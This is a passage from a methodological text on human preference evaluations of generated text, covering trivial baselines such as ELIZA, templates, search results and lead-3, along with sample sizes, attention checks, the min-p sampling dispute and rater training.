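Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then at the University of California San Diego, used ELIZA as a baseline in a series of Turing tests, in which a human interrogator exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and judges whether that partner is human. These studies are not preference evaluations, because the interrogators did not choose the better answer, so they don't show whether anyone would prefer ELIZA's help to GPT-4's. But as in preference tests, a system can do well either because it is good or because the raters are easily satisfied.

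In the earliest study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) recruited volunteers through social media for conversations of up to five minutes. Interrogators judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of 171 games, and GPT-3.5 in 20% of 79 games with its most successful prompt. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on the prompt, and real people in 66%.

The two-point gap between ELIZA and GPT-3.5 has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it doesn't establish that ELIZA was more convincing. In interrogators' first games, GPT-3.5 did better, scoring 26% over 19 games to ELIZA's 15% over 39, though these are small samples. Still, GPT-3.5 did not clearly beat a program from the 1960s, despite being trained on an enormous amount of text.

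Jones and Bergen suggest several reasons for ELIZA's score. ELIZA lacked the wordiness and helpfulness that interrogators associated with language models. Its vague replies seldom contained a mistake that anyone could catch. Some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. None of these is a conversational strength, so the score mainly reflects how the interrogators judged. They were looking for the mannerisms of a modern chatbot and sometimes concluded that a partner without them must be a person. GPT-4's results fit this account. With one prompt, it passed 50% of the time when told to make some spelling and grammar mistakes and 35% when told to make few.

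The next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), used paid participants who each played one game. ELIZA again passed 22% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people. GPT-3.5 passed 50% of the time, using a version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-3.5 had passed only 14% of its 28 games with that prompt in 2023.

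GPT-3.5's pass rate rose between the studies, while ELIZA's did not change. Because ELIZA's rules had also stayed the same, its steady score is evidence against the idea that the paid participants were easier to fool. The cause of GPT-3.5's rise remains unclear, since OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime and the 2023 volunteers could play repeatedly and learn from experience. A fixed rule gives researchers a stable point of comparison across studies, unlike a commercial model that changes every few months.

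### What ELIZA's losses established

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the most rigorous study in the series. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then after five minutes picked the one they thought was human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person. Some prompts gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

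| Machine | Psychology students | Paid participants | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 (22%) |

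Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a manipulation check. A machine passes this kind of test if interrogators can't tell it from a person, which means a win rate of about 50%, but interrogators who weren't paying attention and just guessed would also produce that rate. ELIZA won far fewer than half its games in both groups, so the interrogators can't all have been guessing.

This matters most for Llama, whose 56% is close to what guessing would produce. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because it pulls every win rate towards 50%. For GPT-4.5, ELIZA's losses rule out the possibility that interrogators misunderstood the question and picked the partner they thought was a machine. If they had, ELIZA should have won most of its games.

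ELIZA's 23% win rate, however, is compatible with nearly half the verdicts being guesses. If half had been coin tosses and the other half always correct, ELIZA would have won 25% of its games. That much guessing could hide a modest ability to recognise Llama. An easily beaten baseline shows that raters can detect a large difference, but they may still miss small ones.

ELIZA also helps to show how much the persona contributed. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a 1960s pattern matcher, in either group of participants. Neither group was large, though, and in the combined data GPT-4.5 led by 12 points with a margin of error of about 11, so it was probably a little more convincing. Adding the persona, a few paragraphs about how to behave, raised GPT-4.5's win rate by another 37 points, about three times its lead over ELIZA without the persona.

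The interrogators' stated reasons are consistent with this. They most often cited linguistic style (27% of reasons) and how the conversation flowed (23%), and they cited knowledge or reasoning much less often. The short conversations don't seem to explain the models' success either, since GPT-5 also won at least half its games in a follow-up with 15-minute conversations.

One obvious explanation for the persona's success is that short, slangy replies are enough to pass for human. ELIZA is a poor test of this because it talks like a therapist. A better baseline for this purpose would be a rule-based program with a stock of casual answers, such as "lol not much, u?", and no language model. If it won 50% of its games, GPT-4.5's result would be weak evidence of the model's ability to hold a conversation. In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen conceded that critics could always ask for a more challenging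 baseline than ELIZA.

### Templates for restaurant descriptions

Templates have done much better than ELIZA where the task is to put known facts into words. The E2E NLG Challenge, a 2017 research competition, asked for short restaurant descriptions based on facts such as the name, type of food, price range, area and customer rating. Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems, and Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018), in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, had crowd workers judge 20 of them along with the organisers' own neural system. Most entries were neural networks trained on about 42,000 descriptions written by crowd workers. Three filled templates, and two used hand-built rules or a grammar.

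The workers ranked five descriptions of the same restaurant, with ties allowed. They judged quality and naturalness in separate tasks, and Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) give the wording of both questions in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*. For quality, workers saw the list of facts and judged the description's grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors". For naturalness, they did not see the facts and were asked, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?"

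The table shows where eight of the 21 systems ranked. A range means the votes could not reliably separate a system from its neighbours.

| System | Method | Quality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Neural, checks output against the facts | 1 | 2–3 |
| TUDA | Hand-written templates | 2–4 | 5–10 |
| DANGNT | Rules | 3–5 | 5–8 |
| TGen | Organisers' neural system, checks output | 3–6 | 4–8 |
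| TR2 | Templates extracted from the training texts | 15–16 | 20–21 |
| FORGe3 | Templates extracted from the training texts | 15–16 | 20–21 |
| Chen | Neural, no check of finished output | 20–21 | 2–4 |
| Sheff2 | Neural, no check of finished output | 20–21 | 1 |

Sheff2 came first for naturalness but shared last place for quality. For example, given a coffee shop called Cotto, it produced "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." A native speaker could easily have written that sentence, and only a worker with the list of facts could tell that it was wrong. In a separate task, crowd workers found that 26% of Sheff2's descriptions conveyed all the facts and added nothing, compared with 74% for both Slug and TUDA.

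Sheff2 and Chen also wrote the shortest descriptions, averaging 16 or 17 words, while TUDA wrote the longest, averaging 31. Leaving out facts makes it easier to write a smooth sentence, which may have helped the two neural systems on naturalness but hurt them on quality.

The five neural systems at the bottom for quality all lacked a final step that compares candidate descriptions with the facts and marks down those with omissions. The higher-ranked neural systems of the same general design all had some version of this step. A hand-written template like TUDA doesn't need it, because its author decides in advance which facts go where. A developer whose neural system lost to TUDA on quality would therefore have had good reason to add such a step.

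Naturalness ratings varied among the template systems. Dušek and colleagues observe that template systems fill the bottom group, but both of those systems extracted their templates automatically from the crowd workers' texts, probably along with some of the mistakes. TUDA, which used handwritten templates, finished in the upper half. A loss by one automatically built template system therefore doesn't show that templates are a weak baseline.

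The team should not choose its template by automatic scores either. TUDA ranked 14th of the 21 systems on an average of five measures of word overlap with human-written descriptions, but the raters ranked it much higher. A team relying on those scores would have had reason to leave out one of the strongest simple competitors, as with lead-3 on Reddit posts.

TUDA's descriptions were repetitive, a serious weakness that neither question could reveal. With restaurant names removed, its descriptions of 630 sets of facts contained only 143 different three-word sequences, compared with 5,166 in a set of human-written descriptions of the same size. Someone who reads twenty of TUDA's in a row will find them monotonous, but the raters judged one restaurant at a time. If variety matters to the product, raters need to see several outputs from the same system together.

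### Templates for knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a footballer and the clubs he played for. *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of turning such facts about people into short biographies: a template system, a neural system and Wikipedia's human writers. Crowd workers rated 70 texts from each on a scale of 1 to 5.

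| Source of the text | Quality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 3.74 | 3.73 |
| Neural system | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| Human writers | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Templates scored highest for both quality and naturalness, which meant whether a native speaker could have written the text. In the restaurant competition, by contrast, the best template system trailed several neural ones for naturalness. But the gaps in this study were at most a fifth of a point. The difference between the template and neural systems was statistically significant for naturalness but not for quality, and Mahlaza and colleagues advise caution about these tests because the ratings were not normally distributed.

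The examples give a better reason for caution. The neural system described the archaeologist Wilhelm Dörpfeld as "a Germany Architect of Barmen and a member of the", and ended the sentence there. Raters gave this text an average of 3.8 for quality, and gave 3.6 to the template's version, which was grammatical apart from "a Architect". Another neural text described a footballer's debut in "a 2-2 win over Manchester City" and scored 3.7, above the average for human writers.

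Mahlaza and colleagues found no significant link between a neural text's ratings and whether it left out or invented facts. Only seven of the neural texts had neither fault, so the comparison could have missed a real effect. The raters also seem to have judged the texts without seeing the underlying facts, in which case they could not have noticed omissions. In the restaurant competition, the quality question had almost the same wording, but the raters could see the facts, and systems that left facts out ranked at the bottom.

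As an attention check, the researchers asked participants to select particular ratings, and they excluded the 21 of 50 who failed. But a rater could follow that instruction without noticing that a sentence stops halfway, and the scores for the Dörpfeld text suggest that some of the remaining raters weren't reading closely. Including a few deliberately damaged texts would have tested this directly. Without them, the template's narrow lead is weak evidence that its texts were better, and just as weak evidence that the three sources were equally good.

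The two studies don't show how good templates are in general. A hand-written template does well when raters can check the facts, because it rarely gets them wrong. When raters see only the text, a fluent neural system can leave out or invent facts without being rated lower. A team that reports beating a template should therefore also report what it asked the raters and what it showed them, since changing either could reverse the result.

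### The top search result

Few tasks given to a general-purpose assistant come with a list of facts to put into a template, so the most natural simple baseline is the page that a search engine would have returned. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) included this baseline in a test of a Google system that answers each question with a custom interactive web page. The test also included an ordinary chat answer in Markdown (the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and tables), the model's output as plain text, and web pages that freelance designers had made for the same prompts at $100 to $130 each.

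The team used two sets of about 100 prompts. One came from LMArena (now Arena), and the team wrote or selected the other to cover requests for information. Two raters judged each pair and could answer neutral. Each cell gives the share of judgments for the first-named competitor, then the share for the second.

| Comparison | LMArena prompts | Information-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result against chat answer | 52.2% to 44.4% | 60.0% to 36.0% |
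| Top search result against plain text | 58.9% to 38.3% | 70.5% to 24.0% |
| Chat answer against plain text | 81.1% to 1.1% | 84.0% to 13.5% |
| Generated page against chat answer | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
| Generated page against top search result | 90.0% to 6.7% | 73.5% to 19.0% |

On the LMArena prompts, the search result won 54% of non-neutral judgments. The margin of error is at least seven points, so raters had no clear preference between the search result and the chat answer. On the information-seeking prompts, the search result won 62.5%, a clear lead even after accounting for two raters judging the same pairs.

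The chat answer did poorly, but the choice of prompts probably contributed. Many of the information-seeking prompts ask for something to look at, such as "flags with stars", "Met Gala outfits" or "map of the world", and a web page with pictures has an obvious advantage over text for these. The result may not hold for questions that a paragraph can answer.

Presentation mattered to these raters, who preferred the formatted chat answer to the plain-text version by 81.1% to 1.1% on the LMArena prompts. If the two versions had the same words, which the paper doesn't specify, nearly all of that difference came from formatting. The search result's lead was also larger against the plain text than against the formatted answer on both sets of prompts.

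On the LMArena prompts, the ratings and the direct comparisons disagree about whether the chat answer beats the search result. The chat answer has an Elo rating of 1,438 and the search result 1,352. Elo ratings work like Bradley–Terry scores, and this gap predicts that the chat answer should win about 62% of the decisive comparisons between the two, but it won 46%. The rating combines results against all opponents, and the chat answer gained a lot from its lopsided win over plain text. An indirect prediction went wrong in the same way for the 2019 summarisers, so the direct comparison is the better guide here.

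Raters preferred the generated page to the search result by a wide margin on both sets of prompts, so a search engine alone would not have done as well. On the information-seeking prompts, the search result was a stronger baseline than the chat answer. The generated page won 73.5% of judgments against the search result and 90.5% against the chat answer. On the LMArena prompts, the chat answer was the stronger baseline. A team that isn't sure which will be stronger for its own prompts should run both.

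The test left out speed, one of the search result's main advantages. Leviathan and colleagues openly acknowledge this omission: they showed raters finished pages, though generating a page could take a minute or two. A user with a simple question might well prefer an adequate page now to a better one in two minutes.

A search result is also a less trivial baseline than three copied sentences, because search engines rank pages with trained models and people wrote many of those pages. If a chat answer ties with a search result, raters thought it added little to an existing page, but the answer may still be good.

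The team with the household repairs model could run this baseline in two forms. One would show the top search result as it appears on the web, with its photographs and diagrams. The other would copy the passage that answers the question into the same plain layout as the model's answers. If the web page wins 50% of its comparisons with the model and the copied passage wins 20%, raters mostly liked the page's presentation, and the team might improve the model's answers by adding diagrams. If both win 50%, a search already returns advice that raters like as much as the model's.

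## Running the baseline with human raters

Teams should test a trivial baseline with the same questions, raters and instructions as every other system. They can unintentionally put it at a disadvantage, for instance by choosing it late or leaving stray web formatting in its text. The team with the household repairs model can avoid most of these problems by settling the details before the raters vote.

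### Fixing the plan

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration, in which researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. This practice is rare in research on generated text. A survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that only 13% of papers explicitly stated their hypotheses.

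A lighter form of preregistration takes almost no effort. For *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an experiment with LLM judges, the researchers committed their hypotheses, tests and selection rules to version control before the first evaluation. The paper lists every later change with its date and the state of the experiment at the time. A public registry offers more assurance, but even a private record makes it harder to omit a baseline whose high score is embarrassing.

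The repairs team's plan should state the exact rule for each baseline, which pairs to compare, how many comparisons to run, how to treat ties and when to exclude a rater. It should also define what counts as beating the baseline. With enough votes, a 51% win rate is statistically significant, but few people would think it justified months of training. The team could commit to claiming an improvement only if the whole 95% interval for the trained model's win rate against the baseline lies above 55%.

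### Preparing and showing the outputs

Baseline outputs need the same truncation and formatting as the other outputs. If Ziegler and colleagues had let lead-3 run longer than the model's summaries, its wins might have come from the extra facts.

Copied text often includes signs of where it came from, such as datelines, photo captions and "click here" links. A script should strip these from every output, or raters will learn to recognise the baseline after a few examples. If the baseline tests formatting, the script should leave that formatting in place.

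Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, or that one of the systems is a baseline. The team should randomise the order of the answers on screen for each comparison and record it, since voters on Arena favoured the answer on the left.

The model and baseline comparisons should go into one shuffled batch for one pool of raters. If one group judges the model in March and another judges the baseline in May, a gap between the two win rates may come from differences between the raters. This is one possible reason the 2019 summarisation results were inconsistent with each other.

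### Choosing the pairs

The baseline should meet the model, the reference and the supervised model, and each of these comparisons answers a different question.

If the team doesn't compare the baseline and the model directly, it has to infer the winner from common opponents, which gave the wrong answer for the Reddit summaries. Inference also takes more comparisons. Suppose the baseline wins 50% of its comparisons with the tradespeople and the model wins 57%. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives a planning figure of 796 observations per condition to tell those two rates apart, so the team would need about 1,600 comparisons. With those rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the language model would beat the baseline 57% of the time, and about 400 direct comparisons would be enough to detect that.

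Unless raters compare the baseline directly with the reference, nobody knows how hard the reference is to beat. In 2019, even lead-3 beat the references easily.

Developers often present an RLHF model's win over the supervised model as the benefit of RLHF, so it matters whether the baseline beats the supervised model too. Lead-3 easily beat the 2019 supervised model, and a reader who didn't know this could give RLHF too much credit.

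### How many comparisons

The number depends on the smallest lead the team wants to be able to detect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, Lee's general formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(4d²) = 1.96/d²

where d is again the true win rate's margin over 50%. (That 1.96 appears on both sides is a coincidence.) The table gives rounded results, with 90% power for comparison.

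| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 57% | 400 | 540 |
| 60% | 195 | 265 |
| 75% | 30 | 40 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures exclude ties, so if raters declare a tie in a fifth of comparisons, the team needs about 245 comparisons to get 195 decisive votes.

A test that is too small can also mislead when its result is significant. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two systems where 65% of people prefer one to the other. A test with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 have to choose the same system for the result to be significant, so any significant win for the better system will show a preference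 of 72% or more. A team that publishes only the significant results of tests this small will therefore exaggerate its lead.

Lee suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. In his example, a pilot win rate of 56% from 50 votes implies that the full test needs 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the team can't tell whether it needs 70 votes or many thousands. The team would do better to plan for the smallest lead that matters to it. A pilot is still useful for finding confusing instructions and very one-sided pairs.

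### Three raters for each question

Many teams collect three votes per question and count the majority, which exaggerates the lead, as it did in the 2019 test. Suppose each rater independently prefers the model's answer with probability 57%:

All three prefer it: 0.57³ = 0.185

Exactly two prefer it: 3 × 0.57² × 0.43 = 0.419

Majority win rate: 0.185 + 0.419 = 0.604

Taking the majority vote of three raters here turns a 57% preference among individual raters into a 60% win rate. Two papers could report these different figures for the same pair of systems, so reports have to specify which measure they used. The size of the increase depends on how disagreement is spread across questions. If the three raters always agreed, the majority figure would stay at 57%.

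Majority voting reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of votes. Under the independence assumption, the team would need about 180 questions with three votes each (540 votes) to detect this preference, compared with 400 questions with one vote each. Using three raters per question makes sense when questions or outputs take a lot of time or money to produce, or when the team wants to measure how often raters agree.

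### The cost of adding a baseline

A developer may object that votes on a copied paragraph leave fewer for the comparison that matters. Suppose the repairs team can collect 1,200 decisive votes, one per question, and its model's true win rate over the tradespeople is 70%. If the team uses them all to compare the model with the tradespeople, the 95% interval will run from about 67% to 73%.

The team could instead collect 400 votes on the model against the baseline, which is likely to be the closest pair, and 200 on each of the four pairs that match the model or the baseline with the tradespeople or the supervised model. The interval for the 70% win rate then widens to about 64% to 76%. Both intervals are far above 50%, so the extra thousand votes would hardly have changed the conclusion. In return, the team can detect a 57% win rate against the baseline and 60% in the other pairs.

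Even fewer votes are needed when one side wins almost every comparison. If the true win rate is as high as lead-3's 97% over the Reddit references, ten posts give a significant result about 97% of the time, but only a very rough estimate of the win rate.

The objection is stronger when the main comparison is close. If the model beats the tradespeople only 53% of the time, the team needs about 2,200 votes to distinguish that from 50%, and may have none left for the baseline. The team should still want to know whether giving the same reply to every question also wins about half the time, and a hundred votes would give a rough answer.

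### What to record besides the choice

Because an overall choice combines everything a rater noticed, the team should also ask for separate scores for accuracy, coverage (whether the answer includes everything the user needs) and style. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) similarly recommends scoring readability, relevance and faithfulness independently, and adding measures of comprehension or behaviour. The repairs team could ask some raters which valve they would close first, since a vague but reassuring answer might score well on style and still leave them unable to say.

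Raters should make the overall choice before they see the other questions, because a question about accuracy may make them give accuracy more weight in that choice. Even then, people who like an answer tend to rate everything about it highly. An electrician or plumber who checks a sample of answers for errors, without seeing the votes, provides a more independent measure of accuracy.

Asking raters to explain their choice in one sentence on every tenth comparison is usually affordable. Someone who doesn't know which system wrote which answer should sort the explanations into categories, because a person who knows can easily find support for the system they prefer.

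The interface should also record the time spent on each comparison. Two 300-word answers take over two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a rater who votes after 15 seconds can't have read both in full.

### Attention checks are not baselines

An attention check is a question with a known right answer. If the question is about a dripping tap and one of the two answers is about gutters, a rater who picks the gutters was not paying attention. A single check catches a guesser only half the time, so each rater needs several. With five checks, excluding everyone who misses one removes 97% of guessers, but if careful raters slip on one check in fifty, it also removes about 10% of them. Allowing one miss keeps almost all the careful raters and lets through 19% of the guessers.

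A baseline comparison tests which criterion raters apply, and it has no known right answer. On RSI Arena, voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks that used off-topic answers, yet they still tended to choose the longer answer. The voters were evidently reading, but the checks couldn't show whether they rewarded length or content. A baseline that picks the longest of eight sampled answers could have helped distinguish the two.

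A rater who prefers the fixed reply to a plumber's answer should stay in the data. The team should exclude raters only for failing the checks named in its plan, and should report the win rates with and without the excluded raters.

### The missing baseline in the min-p study

A 2025 dispute over sampling methods showed how much can depend on one simple baseline. Sampling methods determine how a language model picks its next token. Basic sampling draws from all tokens according to their probabilities, and a higher temperature raises the chance of picking unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 90%. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below some fraction, such as 5%, of the most likely token's probability.

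In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p and had people score sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. After excluding the 16 of 70 participants who failed attention checks, they reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p. The paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then reported that the public data also included participants' scores for basic sampling. These scores made up a third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues had not mentioned them in their paper but later added them to the final version. The table shows the average quality scores.

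| Setting | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower diversity, temperature 1 | 7.55 | 5.96 | 7.06 |
| Lower diversity, temperature 2 | 7.76 | 5.43 | 7.62 |
| Lower diversity, temperature 3 | 6.75 | 5.75 | 7.74 |
| Higher diversity, temperature 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| Higher diversity, temperature 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| Higher diversity, temperature 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |

Min-p has the highest score in every row only if basic sampling is left out. Basic sampling beats it in the first two rows, and min-p is only slightly ahead at temperatures 1 and 2 in the higher-diversity setting. Min-p leads basic sampling by a sizeable margin only at temperature 3. The story diversity scores follow much the same pattern, except that min-p's lead at temperature 3 is small in the higher-diversity setting.

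Basic sampling has no setting besides temperature, so its two scores at each temperature measure the same method twice. At temperature 1 they differ by 0.41, far more than min-p's lead of 0.06 in the higher-diversity row. This is partly because participants judged only three stories per configuration. Adding participants makes the ratings of those three stories more precise, but gives little information about what else the method would write.

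Top-p was also a weak baseline in the lower-diversity setting, where it kept only the top 10% of probability and scored about 2 out of 10 for diversity. The original analysis pooled all the settings into one test, so these poor scores helped min-p's overall result. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests in the higher-diversity setting, comparing min-p with each of the other methods. Five were significant at the 5% level. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, only min-p's lead over basic sampling on quality at temperature 3 remained significant.

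The two teams also disagreed about the participants' written comments. Nguyen and colleagues reported that participants frequently found min-p's stories more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues read the same comments and counted more participants who preferred basic sampling than who preferred min-p.

Restoring the scores changed the table but not the paper's conclusion. In a blog post, Schaeffer objects that the final version left its methods and results otherwise unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study and say it reinforced their findings, while Schaeffer and colleagues say min-p led only in settings where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. The original scores support the narrower claim that min-p may preserve quality at very high temperatures, but they don't show that it improves on basic sampling at the ordinary temperature of 1.

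### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Even with every baseline included, a ranking may be too close to rely on. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model on a leaderboard. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to check whether the order changes. Because of this check, any reversal it reports is real, though it can miss fragile rankings.

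Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of a newer version of GPT-4. In those two votes, it had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

This is a worst case, since nobody would lose exactly those two votes by accident. It mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. On MT-bench, which has 80 fixed questions and expert raters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was less fragile because of its raters and questions. They also found that fragility depends on the gap between scores, so the reason may instead be that GPT-4 had a larger lead over Claude-v1 on MT-bench.

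When two systems are compared directly, anyone can do this check by hand, because reversing the result means removing one more win than the winner's lead. Lead-3 beat the RLHF model on about 563 of 1,024 Reddit posts and lost on 461, so reversing that result would mean removing roughly a hundred wins, or a tenth of the test. On news, it would mean removing about a fifth of the test. If the repairs model beats its baseline by 204 votes to 196, removing nine wins puts the baseline ahead, so the team should not claim a win.

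### A reporting checklist

Published human evaluations often omit basic details of their design. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed human evaluations of long generated texts and found that 15% of papers did not give the sample size and 23% did not give the number of raters. None used a power calculation to choose the sample size. The median sample was 170. If each item gets one decisive vote, that is enough to detect a win rate of about 61% with 80% power. *Better than Random* (2024) found that up to 39.3% of papers did not explain how they chose the inputs.

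Standard forms for reporting human evaluations help only if they are filled in completely. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French grammar, includes a form that lists twelve paid, non-expert evaluators but leaves the statistical power as the placeholder "X".

A report on a preference test with a trivial baseline should include:

- the exact rule for each baseline, how much the team tuned it, and any baselines it tried and dropped
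- the number of inputs and how the team chose them
- the truncation and formatting of each system's outputs, with their average lengths
- the number of raters, their expertise and pay, and the full instructions
- the number of votes per input, and whether the win rates count individual votes or majorities
- wins, losses, ties and a 95% interval for every pair, including those the new system lost
- the smallest win rate the test had an 80% chance of detecting
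- the attention checks, the pass rate, the exclusion rule and the results without exclusions
- the separate scores for accuracy, coverage and style, the written reasons and the time per comparison
- the number of statistical tests and any correction for it
- the dated plan and every departure from it
- the outputs and individual votes, without which Schaeffer and colleagues could not have found the missing baseline

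## Finding out why a baseline won

When a trivial baseline beats the references, there are three likely explanations. Raters may have used a shortcut, such as choosing whichever text they recognised from the source. The references may have been so poor that almost any competent text would beat them. Or the baseline's rule may be a good way to do the task. The win rate can be the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different response.

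The best worked example is the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, which followed up OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiment. The team put a lot of effort into training its raters, but lead-3 still beat the reference summaries on news.

### A check for each explanation

To test whether raters relied on a shortcut, a team can ask careful readers to judge some of the same pairs without seeing the votes. If raters did rely on one, the careful readers should reverse many of the baseline's wins. The team can also include a summary made of three sentences copied from the least important part of the article. If that summary also beats the references, raters are rewarding copying itself.

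Researchers can test the references by reading the ones that lost badly, along with a similar number that won. A fault found in half of the losing references explains little if half of the winners have it too. Researchers can also commission new references and run the baseline against them, but this costs more.

To find out whether the baseline is good at the task, the team needs ratings on a fixed scale as well as choices, because the preferred text in a pair may still be bad. If the baseline's average rating is close to the top of the scale, raters found little to improve. The team can also test how well the output serves its purpose, for example by having people answer questions about an article after reading only the summary.

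Suppose the team with the household repairs model finds that a passage copied from the top search result beats the tradespeople's answers in 62% of comparisons. A plumber who wrote none of the answers reads 20 pairs that the passage won and 20 that it lost. If she prefers the tradesperson's answer in 15 of the pairs that the passage won, the raters missed something. If she mostly agrees with the raters and notices that the tradespeople's losing answers skip steps any plumber would know, the problem is in those answers. If the losing answers are sound and she still prefers the passage, the passage is probably good advice.

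More than one explanation can be true at once, as happened with lead-3 on news.

### Training the raters

OpenAI's researchers write in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the 2020 study, that their earlier raters often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time the researchers hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so raters had less to gain from rushing.

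New raters were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the project, 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. Raters could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. The team dismissed the weakest raters.

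Before comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, raters had to write down what they understood from each one without seeing the post. This exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who already knew the story, and made it harder to choose a summary just by looking for copied sentences.

On pairs of Reddit summaries from one supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. In 2019, raters had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, but that gap had disappeared by 2020.

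The 77% agreement is limited evidence about lead-3 for two reasons. The team selected and trained raters to agree with the researchers, so high agreement shows that the raters applied the researchers' standard, but not that it was right. The figure also comes from Reddit posts, and the raters of news summaries had only a reduced version of the quality control. Two raters agreed on about 67% of pairs of news summaries.

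The study's data allow a more direct test of the copying shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording appeared in the same order in the source, then calculated how often people preferred the summary that copied more. For the Reddit pairs from that supervised model, raters did so 58% of the time and the researchers who had trained them 62%, so the raters were no fonder of copied text than the researchers. For news pairs from a single model, raters preferred the summary that copied more 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The summaries in these news pairs probably differed less in copying than lead-3 and a reference do, so a weak preference for copying could still have helped lead-3. But these raters clearly weren't using copying as a shortcut in the way the OpenAI team had suspected in 2019.

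### Adjusting lead-3 for length

The news raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, where 7 meant an excellent representation of the article. The table gives the results for lead-3, the references and four models. The last column is the average increase in score per 100 extra characters, which the team estimated separately for each system.

| System | Average length (characters) | Quality | Increase per 100 characters |
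|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| T5, trained on the news references | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| Supervised model trained on the news references | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Larger RLHF model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Smaller RLHF model, trained on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |

Lead-3 beat the references by 0.69 points, but it was also about 50% longer. To estimate its score at the references' length, the team reduced it by 0.34 points for each 100 characters of difference:

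6.23 − 0.34 × (475 − 314)/100 = 5.68

On this calculation, length explains 0.55 of the 0.69 points, or about 80% of the gap. Lead-3 still scores slightly higher than the references, 5.68 to 5.54.

The result changes if we lengthen the references instead of shortening lead-3. Longer references scored only 0.14 points higher per 100 characters, so at 475 characters their estimated score is

5.54 + 0.14 × (475 − 314)/100 = 5.77

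That leaves a gap of 0.46 points, and length explains only a third of lead-3's advantage. The two answers differ because an extra sentence from the article apparently helped more than an extra line in a reference. Length explains some but not all of lead-3's advantage in both calculations. The 80% figure is much less certain than that conclusion.

The same method gives absurd results when the lengths are further apart. Stretching the larger RLHF model's summaries from 175 to 314 characters gives

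5.25 + 0.87 × (314 − 175)/100 = 6.46

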